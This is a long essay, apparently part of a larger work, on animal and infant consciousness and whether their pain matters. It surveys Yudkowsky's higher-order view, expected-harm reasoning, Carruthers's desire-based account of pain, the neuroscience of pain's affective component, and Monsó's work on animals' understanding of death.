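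In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren't Conscious and I Know Why*, Rival Voices traces the claim about newborns to 2015, when Yudkowsky said he would be more shocked to learn that a newborn was sentient than that a cow was. He argued for the claim again at a conference in 2023. In the tweet that prompted Jemist's post, he had said that neither chickens nor GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, is sentient. Another of his remarks about chickens set off a wider argument in late 2025.

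Rival Voices classifies this as a higher-order theory and explains it with the question of whether a refrigerator light is always on. Most people think that pain is there whether or not anyone reflects on it, like a light that stays on when the door is shut. On Yudkowsky's view, looking inside turns the light on, so people who check always find it on and wrongly conclude that it never goes off. Introspection therefore can't easily refute his view, but it can't support it either, because nobody can look inside to see whether the light is off.

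Jemist gives the theory about a 15 percent chance of being true and objects mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence in it. Human brains do many strange things, such as predicting their own inputs and binding the senses together, and Jemist sees no argument for singling out self-modelling as the one that produces experience. Jemist also notes that people who meditate or take psychedelic drugs often report feeling more conscious than usual, and that some of them say their sense of self has disappeared. If accurate, these reports are some evidence against a theory on which experience depends on a model of oneself. They don't refute it, because the brain of someone who has lost the ordinary feeling of being a self might still model itself.

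Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied to Jemist in October 2021 by explaining Yudkowsky's reasoning as he understood it. On his account, the method is to ask what causes people to talk about consciousness, then work out what a mind would have to do to talk that way for the same reasons. Soares thinks Yudkowsky has a long list of such things, and that the mirror test is a decent proxy for at least one of them. He compared this to opening the back of a watch. Someone who has seen how the gears turn the hands can be confident about how the watch works, even if other people have many rival theories.

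That would explain the confidence, but Soares does not give the list, so nobody else can check it. The method also has a gap. Writing philosophy about the redness of red takes many abilities that a mind may not need in order to see red. Soares accepts this distinction and says he is not claiming that every conscious being must talk as people do. But then showing that chickens lack some of what lies behind human talk is not enough. Yudkowsky would have to show that they lack something that *feeling* requires, and he does not say in his published remarks how he knows this.

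Rob Bensinger is less certain than Yudkowsky. In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (2021), he writes that consciousness may be so complicated that chickens could have it without feeling pain. It might have evolved for some odd purpose, such as remembering the smell of one's kin, since an animal can learn to avoid injury without being conscious of anything. Eli Tyre answered that it would be very surprising if humans and chickens were both conscious but only humans were conscious of pain, because pain should be one of the first things that animals evolved to be conscious of. Bensinger said he would probably bet on Tyre's side, though not with much confidence. Tyre's argument is stronger, because although a chicken could be conscious of its kin's smell and not of the pain of a broken wing, nothing about chickens suggests this.

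The post *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense* adds that nearly every scientist who studies animal consciousness thinks that mammals, birds and human infants are conscious. *An emerging new picture of animal consciousness* (2024) reported that 88 researchers had signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which refers to "strong scientific support" for consciousness in other mammals and in birds. This agreement is strong evidence, but it would be stronger if the experts had a test for consciousness that everyone accepted. The post also argues that even someone fairly sure of Yudkowsky's theory should not be sure enough to neglect animals.

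### What to do when unsure

A common way to decide under this kind of uncertainty is to calculate the *expected harm*, which is how bad a harm would be multiplied by the chance that it is real. Suppose a farmer has to remove a calf's horn buds and is deciding whether to pay for a local anaesthetic. All the numbers that follow are invented. If the calf can feel pain, the operation will do it 10 units of harm without the anaesthetic and none with it. Paying for the anaesthetic will do the farmer 1 unit of harm.

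The farmer doesn't know which theory of consciousness is true, so he divides his confidence among three. For each theory, he estimates how likely a calf is to feel pain if that theory is true, then multiplies that estimate by his confidence in the theory.

| Theory | Confidence in the theory | Chance that the calf feels pain if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 |
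| Higher-order, simple thoughts (Lurz) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| Higher-order, demanding thoughts (Carruthers in 1989) | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.748 |

The chance that the calf feels pain is about 75 percent, so the expected harm of operating without anaesthetic is 0.748 × 10, or about 7.5 units. That is far more than the anaesthetic's cost of 1 unit, so the farmer should pay for it.

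A farmer might assign a probability of 0.9 to Carruthers's theory, 0.08 to the first-order theory and 0.02 to Lurz's. The chance that the calf feels pain would then be 0.076 + 0.014 + 0.018, or 0.108, and the expected harm would be 1.08 units. This is slightly more than the anaesthetic's cost of 1 unit, so he should still buy it. In general, the anaesthetic is worth buying when the chance of pain is greater than the cost divided by the harm, which is 0.1 in this case.

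Carruthers made his practical advice conditional on his arguments being sound, but did not discuss what to do if they might not be. When severe pain can be prevented with little sacrifice, his advice is reasonable only if one is extremely confident that he was right. Anand and Hickey had reasoned similarly when they recommended anaesthetics for newborns without waiting for proof that newborns feel pain.

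The trouble with this method is that enough tiny chances of harm can outweigh anything. Suppose a poor family needs to plough a field, and ploughing it will kill 100 million roundworms. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that roundworms feel anything and that, if they do, being killed does each one 0.1 units of harm. The expected harm is 100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or 1,000 units. If going hungry would do the family 500 units of harm, then by this method they should not plough the field.

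Halving the chance would make the two sides equal, and nobody can say whether one in 10,000 is a better estimate than one in 20,000 or one in a million. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that nobody knows what consciousness does or how to test for it. This ignorance matters little for a calf, because any chance above one in ten gives the same answer, but for roundworms the decision about the family's dinner depends on a made-up number.

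One response is to ignore chances below some threshold. The New York Declaration calls it irresponsible to ignore a "realistic possibility" that an animal is conscious, and finds such a possibility in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. A rule like this would protect the calf and might let the family plough. But someone has to decide how likely a possibility must be to qualify as realistic, and animals just below that level would count for nothing, however many there were.

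## From 1999: Carruthers's change of mind and what makes pain bad

In *Sympathy and subjectivity*, Carruthers (1999) rejected an assumption usually made in calculations of expected harm, that a calf's pain matters only if the calf feels it. He still held a higher-order theory of consciousness and thought that the mental states of nearly all animals, apart perhaps from the great apes, feel like nothing. But he no longer concluded, as he had in "Brute Experience", that nobody should sympathise with a pain that feels like nothing. He now argued that the most basic mental harm is wanting something and believing that one isn't getting it, which can happen to a being that feels nothing.

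Carruthers could have reached the same result by saying that animal pain is bad whether or not anyone feels it. He thought this would make values independent of all human attitudes and reasoning, which he found very hard to believe. So he asked what a sympathetic observer is sorry about when someone is in pain.

### The masochist and the morphine patient

Carruthers argued that the bad thing about pain is having the sensation while wanting not to. He offered two cases against the view, which most people would hold, that pain is bad because of how it feels. Some masochists put up with pain for the excitement that comes with it, as a patient puts up with having a boil lanced. A *pure* masochist welcomes the pain itself, at least in some settings, and would keep it even if losing it changed nothing else. Carruthers suspected that such people exist, but he needed only the possibility. If one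 person welcomes a sensation that is terrible for another, he argued, the sensation itself cannot be what is bad.

In the other case, some patients on morphine say that their pain feels the same as before but no longer bothers them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had discussed these reports in 1978. Carruthers thought it was clear that such a patient's pain is no longer bad for her, although the sensation remains.

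The two cases make it doubtful that a pain's sensory quality, such as its burning or throbbing, is bad in itself. But ordinary pain is also unpleasant, and the unpleasantness seems to be part of how it feels. Perhaps the morphine patient has lost that part, and the masochist's pain never had it. Carruthers can point out that patients say their pain feels the same, but they may only mean that it is the same kind of pain in the same place. Similarly, someone might say that a song sounds the same but no longer moves her, even though she has lost something she used to feel when she heard it.

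His account also seems to get the explanation backwards. A woman with toothache wants it to stop because it is awful. If it is awful only because she wants it to stop, it is hard to see why she wants that. Carruthers could answer that some desires need no reason, and that evolution gave us this one.

A compromise would be that the harm of pain consists of the sensation and the thwarted desire together. Carruthers replied that a thwarted desire can harm someone when no sensation is involved, so the simplest view is that the thwarted desire alone is the harm in pain too. That is a weak reason, because pain might be a special case. Francescotti later asked whether real suffering needs both the sensation and the thwarted desire, and whether it also needs the belief that one's desire has failed.

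### Failure without disappointment

Carruthers imagined a man called Phenumb to test whether a thwarted desire has to feel bad to deserve sympathy. Phenumb sees, hears and feels pain as other people do, but he feels no pleasure when he succeeds and no distress when he fails. He has projects, knows which ones matter most to him, and asks for help with them. Carruthers thinks we should be sorry for him when a project fails after a long struggle, even though he feels nothing about it.

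This is convincing about disappointment, but Phenumb is still conscious, and he knows what he wants. Carruthers argued that this knowledge makes no difference, because what goes wrong for Phenumb is that he lacks what he wants. It also doesn't matter whether someone endorses the desire. A woman who is giving up smoking may crave a cigarette while wishing not to give in, and we can still feel sorry for her because of the craving. But she and Phenumb are both conscious, so one could accept both examples and still hold that thwarted desires matter only in conscious beings.

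### Desires that fail and desires believed to have failed

People's desires can go unfulfilled without their finding out. Carruthers describes a woman who leaves Earth forever on a rocket with no radio. She has paid for a public statue of her late husband, and some months later lightning destroys it. He thinks this does her no harm, because it has no effect on her mind. He says the same if her children die in a fire after she has gone. He makes an exception if she left to pay for their education, because we may then pity her for making a pointless sacrifice. Many readers will pity her even if she left for some other reason.

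His defence of sympathy for animals does not depend on this judgment. If failures that nobody notices are also harms, animals can be harmed even more easily. The restriction also does not make a painless death harmless, because Carruthers was describing what is bad for someone at a particular moment, and he allowed that people can also be harmed when their lives go less well than they otherwise would have.

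Carruthers requires a belief, but a simple one. A hungry cow need only want to eat and be aware that it is not eating, with the desire and the belief both active at once in the part of its mind that makes decisions. It must be able to represent eating in some way, but it needs no concept of desire, of frustration or of itself. Frey would have said that requiring any belief excludes all animals, because he denied that they have beliefs.

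Pain is harder to fit into this account. In 1999 Carruthers described the thwarted desire as a desire to be rid of a sensation. To believe that this desire has failed, a cow would apparently have to believe that it still has the sensation. But he thought cows could not have beliefs about their own minds.

Carruthers (2004), in *Suffering without Subjectivity*, answers this problem by treating pain as a property that we perceive in our bodies, much as we perceive colour on the surface of a tomato. Someone stung by a bee between the toes can point at her foot and want *that* to go away without thinking about her experience of the foot. A dog with a thorn in its paw can want the same thing, and can believe that the pain is still there, without thinking about its own mind. The dog needs a way of picking out what is wrong with its paw, but it doesn't need to classify its experience as pain.

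Phantom limbs are a problem for the comparison with colour. One patient felt the nails of his missing hand digging into its palm. He put his good hand into a box with a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the missing hand would be. When he opened the good hand, the phantom seemed to open too, and the pain disappeared. Carruthers takes such cases to show that the brain constructs pain as it constructs other perceptions. But the patient had no hand for the pain to be a property of, and the pain was no less bad for him. This suggests that the perceiving matters, not whether the body really has the property perceived.

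In the same paper, Carruthers set aside his claim that pain is bad because it is unwanted, and assumed instead that it is aversive in itself. The change is smaller than it sounds, because he explains that finding a pain awful means wanting very much for it to go away. He also returned to his earlier example of Mary, who screams but says she feels nothing. In his view, if no desire lies behind her screams, she is not in pain in the relevant sense. If she desperately wants the pain to stop and something prevents her from saying so, we should pity her whatever she says.

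### The two parts of pain

The morphine reports conflict with the common beliefs that we mind our pains and that anyone who thinks they are in pain is in pain. Shriver (2006), in *Minding Mammals*, explains how neuroscience removes the conflict. Pain has a *sensory* part, which includes its location, kind and intensity, and an *affective* part, which is how unpleasant it is. The lateral pathway in the nervous system, which includes the somatosensory cortex, processes the sensory part. A separate medial pathway processes the affective part and includes the insula and the *anterior cingulate cortex*, a region towards the front of the inner surface of each half of the brain.

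The medial pathway has far more opioid receptors than the lateral one, which would explain why morphine can stop people minding a pain without removing the sensation. Patients report much the same effect after surgeons destroy part of their anterior cingulate cortex.

*Pain asymbolia*, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the insula, shows a similar pattern. People with asymbolia can tell that a pinprick is painful but don't mind it, and some smile or laugh. They also tend to ignore threatening gestures, so they may have lost a more general concern for their own bodies. Shriver describes a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex who had roughly the opposite problem. This patient felt something "clearly unpleasant" somewhere between the fingertips and the shoulder, but could not say what kind of feeling it was or exactly where it was.

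In 1999 Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to separate the unpleasantness of pain from its intensity in healthy people, who put their hands in moderately painful 47°C water. When the researchers suggested that the pain was more unpleasant, the volunteers rated it as more unpleasant but no more intense. Suggesting that the sensation was stronger raised both ratings. In related experiments, brain scans showed that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex varied with unpleasantness, while activity in the somatosensory cortex varied with intensity. The results support Carruthers's view that minding a pain differs from sensing it. But the volunteers were rating how unpleasant the water felt, which also supports the idea that unpleasantness is a feeling.

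Two animal experiments produced something like asymbolia. Perry Fuchs and colleagues (2004) tied off a spinal nerve in rats to make the left paw unusually sensitive. They then put the rats in a box with a light half and a dark half, which rats normally prefer. They painfully stimulated the sensitive paw when a rat was in the dark half, and stimulated the other paw equally strongly when it was in the light half. The rats began spending much more time in the light. After the researchers damaged the anterior cingulate cortex, the time spent in the light fell to about what it had been before the nerve injury, although the rats still pulled their paws away.

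In a 1996 experiment, monkeys could hold down a button to earn food while researchers heated their skin, or let go to escape the heat and lose the food. In another task, they earned food by pressing a button when the heat dropped from a painful level to a harmless one. After the researchers damaged a region that sends signals to the insula, the monkeys stopped trying to escape but could still tell painful heat from harmless heat.

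The rats may still have minded the pain but no longer been able to learn where it was worse. In another 2004 experiment, chemically stimulating the anterior cingulate cortex made rats avoid a place where they had felt no pain, and blocking its activity stopped them learning to avoid a place where they had been hurt. The experimenters concluded that this region provides an "aversive teaching signal", which fits either interpretation. The monkeys' behaviour is harder to explain as a failure of learning, because they already knew how to escape.

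### What Shriver infers about mammals

Shriver argues that it is reasonable, though not certain, to believe that mammals suffer from pain. All mammals have an anterior cingulate cortex, the brain region that seems to make people mind pain, and it seems to do a similar job in other mammals. Older arguments for animal pain often relied on nerve signals and withdrawal from harm, which are weak evidence because even a headless cockroach can learn to hold its legs clear of an electrified liquid. Birds, reptiles and fish lack an anterior cingulate cortex, but they avoid harmful things too, and something else in their brains may do the same job.

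Shriver thinks a reasonable belief is enough to act on, just as someone with good reason to think a neighbour's children are trapped in a burning house should not wait for certainty. A higher-order theorist can object that rats may mind pain even if it doesn't feel like anything to them. Shriver replies that it is unclear what research could support or refute Carruthers's theory. But if Carruthers is right about harm, the objection no longer matters morally. The rats gave up the dark to protect a sore paw, which is good evidence that they wanted the pain to stop, whether or not they felt it.

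### Three answers compared

The table shows how three answers to what makes pain bad apply to the masochist, the asymbolia patient and a newborn in surgery without anaesthetic. The first answer, "how it feels", is split in two because it can mean either the pain's sensory quality or its unpleasantness. The newborn is assumed to feel pain.

| What makes pain bad | Is the pure masochist's pain bad? | Is the asymbolia patient's? | Is the newborn's? |
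|---|---|---|---|
| How it feels: sensory quality | yes | yes | yes |
| How it feels: unpleasantness | no, if he finds it pleasant | no | yes |
| That it is unwanted | no | no | yes, if the newborn can want it to stop |
| That it is understood | yes | yes | no |

The view that understanding makes pain bad is wrong about all three cases. The masochist and the asymbolia patient both know that they are in pain, but it does not seem bad for them. The newborn has no idea what pain is, yet its pain seems terrible. Requiring that pain be both understood and unwanted to be bad would account for the masochist and the asymbolia patient, but not for the newborn.

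Sensory quality fails too, because if it were what made pain bad, the asymbolia patient's pain would be as bad as anyone's. Unpleasantness and being unwanted both fit these cases, but we can't tell from them which one makes pain bad, because the patient's pain seems to be neither unpleasant nor unwanted. A being that wanted its pain to stop but felt nothing would have pain that was unwanted but not unpleasant, and Carruthers thought most animals were like this.

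### Sympathy that nobody owes

In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* (2005), Carruthers extended the argument from ethics to psychology. A monkey and a shopper may both choose a fruit because they see that it is red, believe that red fruit is ripe, and want ripe fruit. The shopper's experience of red is conscious and the monkey's may not be, but Carruthers thinks consciousness adds nothing to the explanation of either choice. He suggests that we believe animals are conscious partly because we try to imagine their experiences from the inside, and we can imagine only conscious ones.

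Carruthers did not conclude that we owe animals sympathy. *Invertebrate Minds* (2007) distinguishes sympathy that is *appropriate* from sympathy that is *required*. Suppose a serial killer murders a man's family, and the man later finds the killer sinking in quicksand. The killer's terror is the kind of thing one can sympathise with, but nobody could blame the man for feeling none. Carruthers leaves it to moral theory to say when sympathy is required. He favours a theory on which moral rules are those that rational agents would agree to, and in a later essay he describes these agents as choosing rules without knowing any particulars about themselves. He denies that dogs and cats have direct moral claims on us, or allows them only very weak ones.

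So his change of mind has less practical effect than one might expect. He now accepts that sympathy for a calf's pain is appropriate, but not that ignoring it is wrong. The killer is also a poor comparison, because he lost his claim to sympathy through what he did. Carruthers admits this, but replies that not being human might also cancel the claim. Unless there is an independent reason to think so, this reply does not answer Singer's charge of speciesism.

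By 2019 Carruthers had also given up higher-order theory. Simon, in a review of *Human and Animal Minds*, explains that Carruthers now accepts *global workspace theory*, on which a mental state is conscious if its content is available to many systems at once, such as those for reasoning, planning and speech. Many animals have some but not all of these systems. Carruthers argues that our idea of consciousness comes from our own case and doesn't settle how similar another mind must be to ours to count as conscious. He concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether a goldfish is conscious, and he accepts that the same may be true of human infants.

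If pain is bad only when it is conscious, there may be no fact about whether a newborn's pain is bad. The desire account avoids this result if the newborn wants the pain to stop. Carruthers claims only that there are reasonable alternatives to the view that conscious feeling is what matters, not that he has refuted it. Simon is surprised that Carruthers did not go further.

The claim that there is no fact is open to doubt. Simon suggests that "conscious" might refer to a particular natural process in the brain, even though nobody yet knows which one. In that case, there would be an undiscovered fact about the goldfish. Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, adds that the argument depends on what people have in mind when they think about their own experiences, which may differ from person to person.

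### Thermostats, toys and bees

If harm doesn't require feeling, very simple machines might be harmed too. Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if it is useful to interpret it as having them. Carruthers argued that this test is too easy, since a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 70°F and believed that the room was colder. Notes from the *Consciousness And Moral Status Reading Group* (2020) raise similar worries about Carruthers's own view. They ask how an animal's desires differ from an amoeba's response to chemicals, and why mice should matter more than Furbys, which are electronic toy pets, though one comment was that perhaps they shouldn't.

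Carruthers replies that real beliefs and desires are separate states with parts, and how they combine depends on those parts. His example is a honeybee that has learned there is nectar 200 metres from the hive, 30 degrees west of the sun. If it is at the hive and wants nectar, it flies in that direction. If it is at the nectar and wants to go home, it uses the same information to work out the reverse direction, 210 degrees. A thermostat has nothing to recombine in this way. Carruthers also doubts that an Australian digger wasp thinks when it builds the tower over its nest, because it follows a fixed routine and can't make even a minor repair.

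This answers the objection about thermostats but makes newborns a problem for his account. Carruthers says that merely reflex-like movement away from damage is not pain in the sense that matters. A newborn cannot find its way anywhere, and it is hard to show that its wants have the structure he requires. If they don't, its pain is not even an appropriate object of sympathy on his account, although a bee's frustrated search for nectar is. He argues elsewhere that a stable set of moral rules would protect all human beings, but that would give the newborn moral standing without explaining what is bad about its pain.

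The reply also makes sympathy appropriate for machines only slightly more complicated than a thermostat. Tooley's robot that looks for an electrical outlet could store a map, keep track of its battery and plan a route from wherever it was. If someone blocked its way, it would register that it had not reached its goal. Carruthers challenges anyone who wants to add a further condition to show why sympathy requires it. The obvious condition is that the robot must be able to feel something, and Phenumb is not a counterexample because he can feel things.

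## From 2019: what animals and children understand of death

On Carruthers's account, a honeybee's failed search for nectar can be bad for it even if the bee has no concept of failure. Philosophers writing about killing paid more attention to what animals understand, and for decades they agreed that animals do not understand death. Cigman held that death is a misfortune only for a being that grasps it as the end of its own possible future, and she thought that crediting animals with a concept of death took "an imaginative leap". Regan criticised her at length but also doubted that any animal has such a concept. The philosopher Susana Monsó (2019) pointed out in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* that Cigman's side had offered almost no evidence that animals lack a concept of death, and that Cigman's opponents had rarely questioned the assumption.

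Monsó gives two reasons to doubt it. Wild animals see a lot of death, since in most species most of the young die before they mature. Understanding death would also be useful, for example to a mother who could stop putting effort into an infant that will never recover. Monsó admits that neither reason settles the matter. Animals experience gravity all the time too, and they probably have no concept of it. And an animal that understood death might be too frightened to go out and feed.

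### A minimal concept

Monsó argues that a concept of death comes in degrees. Children take about ten years to master it, but we credit them with some understanding well before that. Adults don't grasp it completely either, because nobody can imagine their own mind not existing. If understanding death were all or nothing, we might have to conclude that no human understands it.

Monsó starts from seven ideas that developmental psychologists include in the scientific concept of death. The dead no longer function, and their condition is permanent. All living things die, including oneself, and nobody can put death off forever. Death results from a breakdown of the body, and its timing is unpredictable. Monsó keeps only the first two, loss of function and permanence. If scientists found a way to postpone death forever, the news that Smith had died would still mean what it means now. People can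 also understand death without knowing what causes it, just as they can with arthritis. But someone who expected Smith to get up at any moment would not have understood the news.

On this account, an animal has a minimal concept of death if it can classify some dead individuals as dead, with some reliability, in the following sense:

1. It expects the individual to do what living beings of that kind do.
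2. It grasps that the individual does none of these things.
3. It grasps that the individual cannot do them again.

The first condition distinguishes a corpse from a stone, which doesn't move either. What the animal has to expect depends on what it knows about the living. A monkey with no idea of digestion doesn't have to realise that a dead monkey has stopped digesting. The definition also allows for religious belief, since a Christian who thinks the soul survives still thinks the body has stopped working.

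### Permanence without a sense of time

In *Death is common, so is understanding it*, Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020) argue that an animal can grasp the permanence of death without mental time travel, which some researchers think is required. The animal need only change what it expects of the dead individual. A baboon still expects a sleeping companion to behave like a living baboon. If it stops expecting this of a dead companion, it has put that companion in a different category, and it can do so without picturing the future.

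In *Susana Monsó's Playing Possum*, a review of Monsó's 2024 book, Thomason and Allen (2026) doubt that this is enough. An animal that can reclassify a companion as no longer functioning can presumably also reverse the classification, as a dolphin must when a sick companion it has been holding up recovers. Monsó says a lion would be surprised if a gazelle it had killed got up and ran away. But the lion would then reclassify the gazelle too.

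People would also change their minds if a corpse sat up, so the lion's ability to change its mind is not a serious problem for Monsó. The bigger problem is that not expecting something is different from thinking it impossible. A nurse may stop expecting a patient in a long coma to wake up without believing that he can't. Monsó's definition requires the animal to grasp that the dead *cannot* recover, but a change of category shows only that it no longer expects them to. She could weaken the definition, but then an animal that had only stopped expecting a companion to recover might count as understanding death.

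### What children grasp, and when

Psychologists once thought that children did not understand death until they were nine or ten. According to Menendez, Hernandez and Rosengren (2020), in *Children's Emerging Understanding of Death*, this view changed when researchers began to test the parts of the concept separately. Speece and Brent's review, *Children's understanding of death* (1984), found that between the ages of five and seven, most healthy children in modern urban societies come to understand that death is permanent, ends all life functions and happens to every living thing.

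*Children's and adults' understanding of death* (Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018) reported interviews with 93 British children and 43 adults. The table gives the usual ages from earlier research, followed by the share of each interviewed group that gave purely biological answers.

| Idea | Usual age | Aged 4–5 (19 children) | Aged 6–9 (53 children) | Aged 10–11 (21 children) | Adults (43) |
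|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death is permanent | about 5 | 68% | 74% | 47% | 96% |
| The dead no longer function | 6–7 | 68% | 60% | 38% | 100% |
| All living things die | 6–7 | 42% | 64% | 86% | 93% |
| Death has biological causes | 8–10 | 5% | 30% | 52% | 100% |

The ten- and eleven-year-olds did worse on permanence and loss of function partly because more of them had adopted ideas about an afterlife, and probably not because they had forgotten what they knew at seven. Across all ages, 31 children gave non-biological answers about loss of function, and 29 of them thought that a dead person can dream. A child who believes this could still have Monsó's minimal concept if she knows that the body has permanently stopped working.

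Seeing death may help children understand that it is permanent. In *British and Pakistani children's understanding of death* (2014), Panagiotaki, Nobes and colleagues asked 188 children aged four to seven whether a dead person could ever become a living person. In two Pakistani villages, where children routinely saw people slaughter animals, 59 of 61 said no. In London, 62 of 77 White British children and 37 of 50 British Muslim children said no. But in the 2018 study, children who had lost a relative understood death no better than other children. Perhaps seeing a body matters more than hearing that a grandparent has died.

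Results also depend on how researchers score the answers. Liu and Liu (2024), in *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*, interviewed 114 Chinese children aged five and six. They rated 68 percent as fully understanding permanence, close to the British figure, but 61 percent as fully understanding causes. They gave credit for naming causes such as old age or illness, while the British researchers wanted some account of how the body breaks down.

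National Geographic describes a study in which 10 percent of three-year-olds understood that death is permanent, compared with 58 percent of four-year-olds. So most three-year-olds probably lack even the minimal concept of death, although interviews may underestimate children who are still learning to talk.

### Reacting to death and playing dead

Researchers have to judge what an animal understands from its behaviour, but an animal can respond to death without understanding it. Harvester ants can mistake a living nestmate for a dead one because of its smell and carry it off. Rats similarly bury anaesthetised rats, and even pieces of wood, that experimenters have sprinkled with chemicals found in decaying bodies. Monsó thinks a fixed response to one cue requires no concept.

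Grief is not a reliable sign of understanding death either. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, Monsó pointed out that people grieve when someone they love moves abroad, and that they can read about a stranger's death without grieving. An animal that grieves may miss its companion without understanding that the companion is dead.

The Virginia opossum shows that an animal can even imitate death without understanding it. A threatened opossum goes limp and cold, its breathing and heartbeat slow down, its tongue turns blue, and its anal glands give off a smell of rot. Monsó thinks this is probably as automatic as the widening of our pupils when we are afraid. She argues that it is evidence about the minds of the opossum's predators:

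1. The parts of the display have nothing in common except that they are signs of death.
2. They evolved together because predators were less likely to eat opossums with more convincing displays.
3. So the predators respond to an opossum that seems dead, and not just to one that keeps still.
4. The best explanation is that they have a concept of death.

In an interview for Gizmodo's *Do Animals Understand Death?*, she compared the display to a peacock's tail, which gives biologists an idea of what peahens find attractive.

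Many animals only freeze when threatened, which may work because predators notice movement, but Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró do not rely on those cases. The opossum does much more than freeze, so the first three steps are plausible, but the last is weaker. A peahen can prefer a splendid tail without a concept of health, and a predator might reject cold, limp, stinking meat without a concept of death. Thomason and Allen observe that the opossum seems not just dead but too decayed to eat. In *What animals think of death*, Monsó (2021) accepts that many animals have an inborn aversion to corpses that requires no concept. Her best reply is that disgust at rot would explain the opossum's smell but not its blue tongue or slack face. But a predator might have learned to associate these signs with bad meat.

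A predator that stored the opossum for later and left it unguarded would be better evidence, because it would seem not to expect its prey to get up. Monsó mentions storing as one way an opossum might get a chance to escape. But some predators might store any limp prey by instinct.

### Observations of animals with their dead

Some of the best evidence, in Monsó's view, comes from chimpanzees in Uganda. *Animals' Understanding of Death Can Teach Us About Our Own* (Monsó, 2024) recounts how researchers there watched a group meet a newborn with albinism in 2018. The chimpanzees' fur stood on end, and they gave the calls they use for snakes and unfamiliar people. The alpha male and some allies then killed the infant. Afterwards the group calmly sniffed and poked the body and compared its fur with their own. Monsó infers that they knew the infant could no longer hurt them. That may be right, but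 a frightening creature becomes less frightening once it stops moving, whether or not the observer understands death. Nothing the chimpanzees did showed that they thought the infant would never move again.

Mothers in many species carry their dead young. Monkeys sometimes carry a dead infant in one hand or in the mouth, or let its head go under water while they drink, which they would not do with a live one. Monsó takes this as a sign that they can tell a dead infant from a live one. They might also handle it this way because a dead infant cannot cling to its mother or protest when she is careless.

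The best-known case is an orca called Tahlequah. The American Scholar's *Mortal Coils* reports that her calf lived for half an hour in July 2018 and she carried its body for 17 days and more than 1,000 miles. Around New Year 2025 she lost another calf and carried that one too. Strong attachment and hormones could explain this, even if she didn't know her calves were dead. But carrying a body doesn't show that a mother thinks her baby is alive, since human mothers also want to hold a stillborn child.

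Experiments on elephants and crows are also open to more than one interpretation. When researchers showed African elephants bones, the elephants were as interested in those of strangers as in those of relatives, but much less interested in those of other species. They may just be attracted to the smell of elephants. Crows avoid feeding where they have seen a dead crow, and they mob people they have seen holding one. Both behaviors require only that the crows have learned that the place or person is dangerous.

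On Big Brains, Monsó described a recent report of five elephant calves found buried in Indian tea plantations. All lay on their backs with their legs sticking out of the soil, with elephant footprints and dung nearby. She said she would not be surprised if elephants had buried them, but would not bet on it, because people might have buried them instead.

Two laboratory studies published in 2025 found that mice reliably try to help unconscious companions. The researchers identified two brain regions crucial to this behaviour, the paraventricular nucleus and the medial amygdala. Thomason and Allen think these studies support Monsó's claim that many animals can recognise when another has stopped functioning. But the researchers believe the drive to help is inborn, and Monsó holds that no animal is born with a concept of death. Trying to revive a companion also does not suggest that a mouse thinks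 the companion's condition is permanent.

Better experiments are hard to design. Allen and Hauser proposed repeatedly giving an animal a drug that made it seem dead, to see whether its companions learned that it would wake up. Monsó objects that a drugged animal isn't as cold or still as a corpse, and that if it always wakes up, the test can't show whether its companions understand permanence. She suggests giving animals a device that dispenses rewards and then visibly breaks beyond repair. An animal that immediately gave up on it and looked for another way to get the reward would seem to understand permanent loss of function, though this wouldn't show that it understood death. Giving up immediately matters because most animals eventually stop trying something that no longer works.

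### The critics' case

Many scientists who study how animals respond to death are cautious about saying that animals understand it. One team working on monkeys saw "no reason to believe" that they have a concept of death, and a long review of the primate evidence concluded that great apes are the most likely to have one, but that nobody has shown this yet. According to Semafor's *How animals understand death* (2024), systematic data are lacking partly because the animals with the most interesting reactions, such as elephants and primates, live a long time, so researchers see few deaths.

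The reports they do have may be a biased sample. The psychologists Sarah Brosnan and Jennifer Vonk pointed out in 2019 that if Tahlequah had swum away and let her calf sink, nobody would have published a report. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró reply that leaving a body is just as interesting, because an animal that understands death has little reason to stay. But Monsó lists nine kinds of behaviour that would be evidence of understanding, including both mourning a corpse and abandoning it. If staying and leaving both support the hypothesis, it is hard to see what would count against it.

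Monsó has a partial answer. She says no single observation is enough, and evidence should build up from many kinds of behaviour in the same species. She also predicts that mothers who have lost several infants will abandon a body sooner than mothers losing their first. Long-term field records could disprove this prediction.

Other critics think she has set the standard too low. Humanize (2021) objects that the concept of death is a human one and includes inevitability and unpredictability. But that would mean a five-year-old who knows her grandmother will never come back doesn't understand death, and few people would say that. Thomason and Allen raise a more careful version of this worry. Some philosophers, who think of concepts as the parts of sentence-like thoughts, would probably require more of an animal than Monsó does. To that extent, the disagreement is about what to call a concept.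 Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró accept that animals may not have *our* concept of death.

### Knowing that one will die oneself

An animal could have the minimal concept of death and apply it only to others. Monsó distinguishes thinking that one *can* die from thinking that one *will*. A monkey that has watched leopards kill several companions might generalise that a leopard could kill any monkey. To conclude that a leopard could kill *it*, the monkey would have to think of its own body as able to break down for good, and Monsó suspects that few animals are self-aware enough for that. She thinks it is harder still to learn that death is inevitable, because no individual sees enough deaths to work it out alone. People know it because earlier generations told them. According to Thomason and Allen, her book also considers apparent animal suicides and finds too little evidence to say whether any animal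 understands its own mortality.

Children can also understand that others die before they accept that they will die too. In Liu and Liu's interviews, most of the children who only partly grasped that all living things die thought that they would not die themselves. They gave reasons such as "I'm still young!"

Even a monkey that fled a leopard because it knew the leopard could kill it might not meet Cigman's requirement. No observation so far comes close to showing that any animal meets it.

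### What would follow for killing

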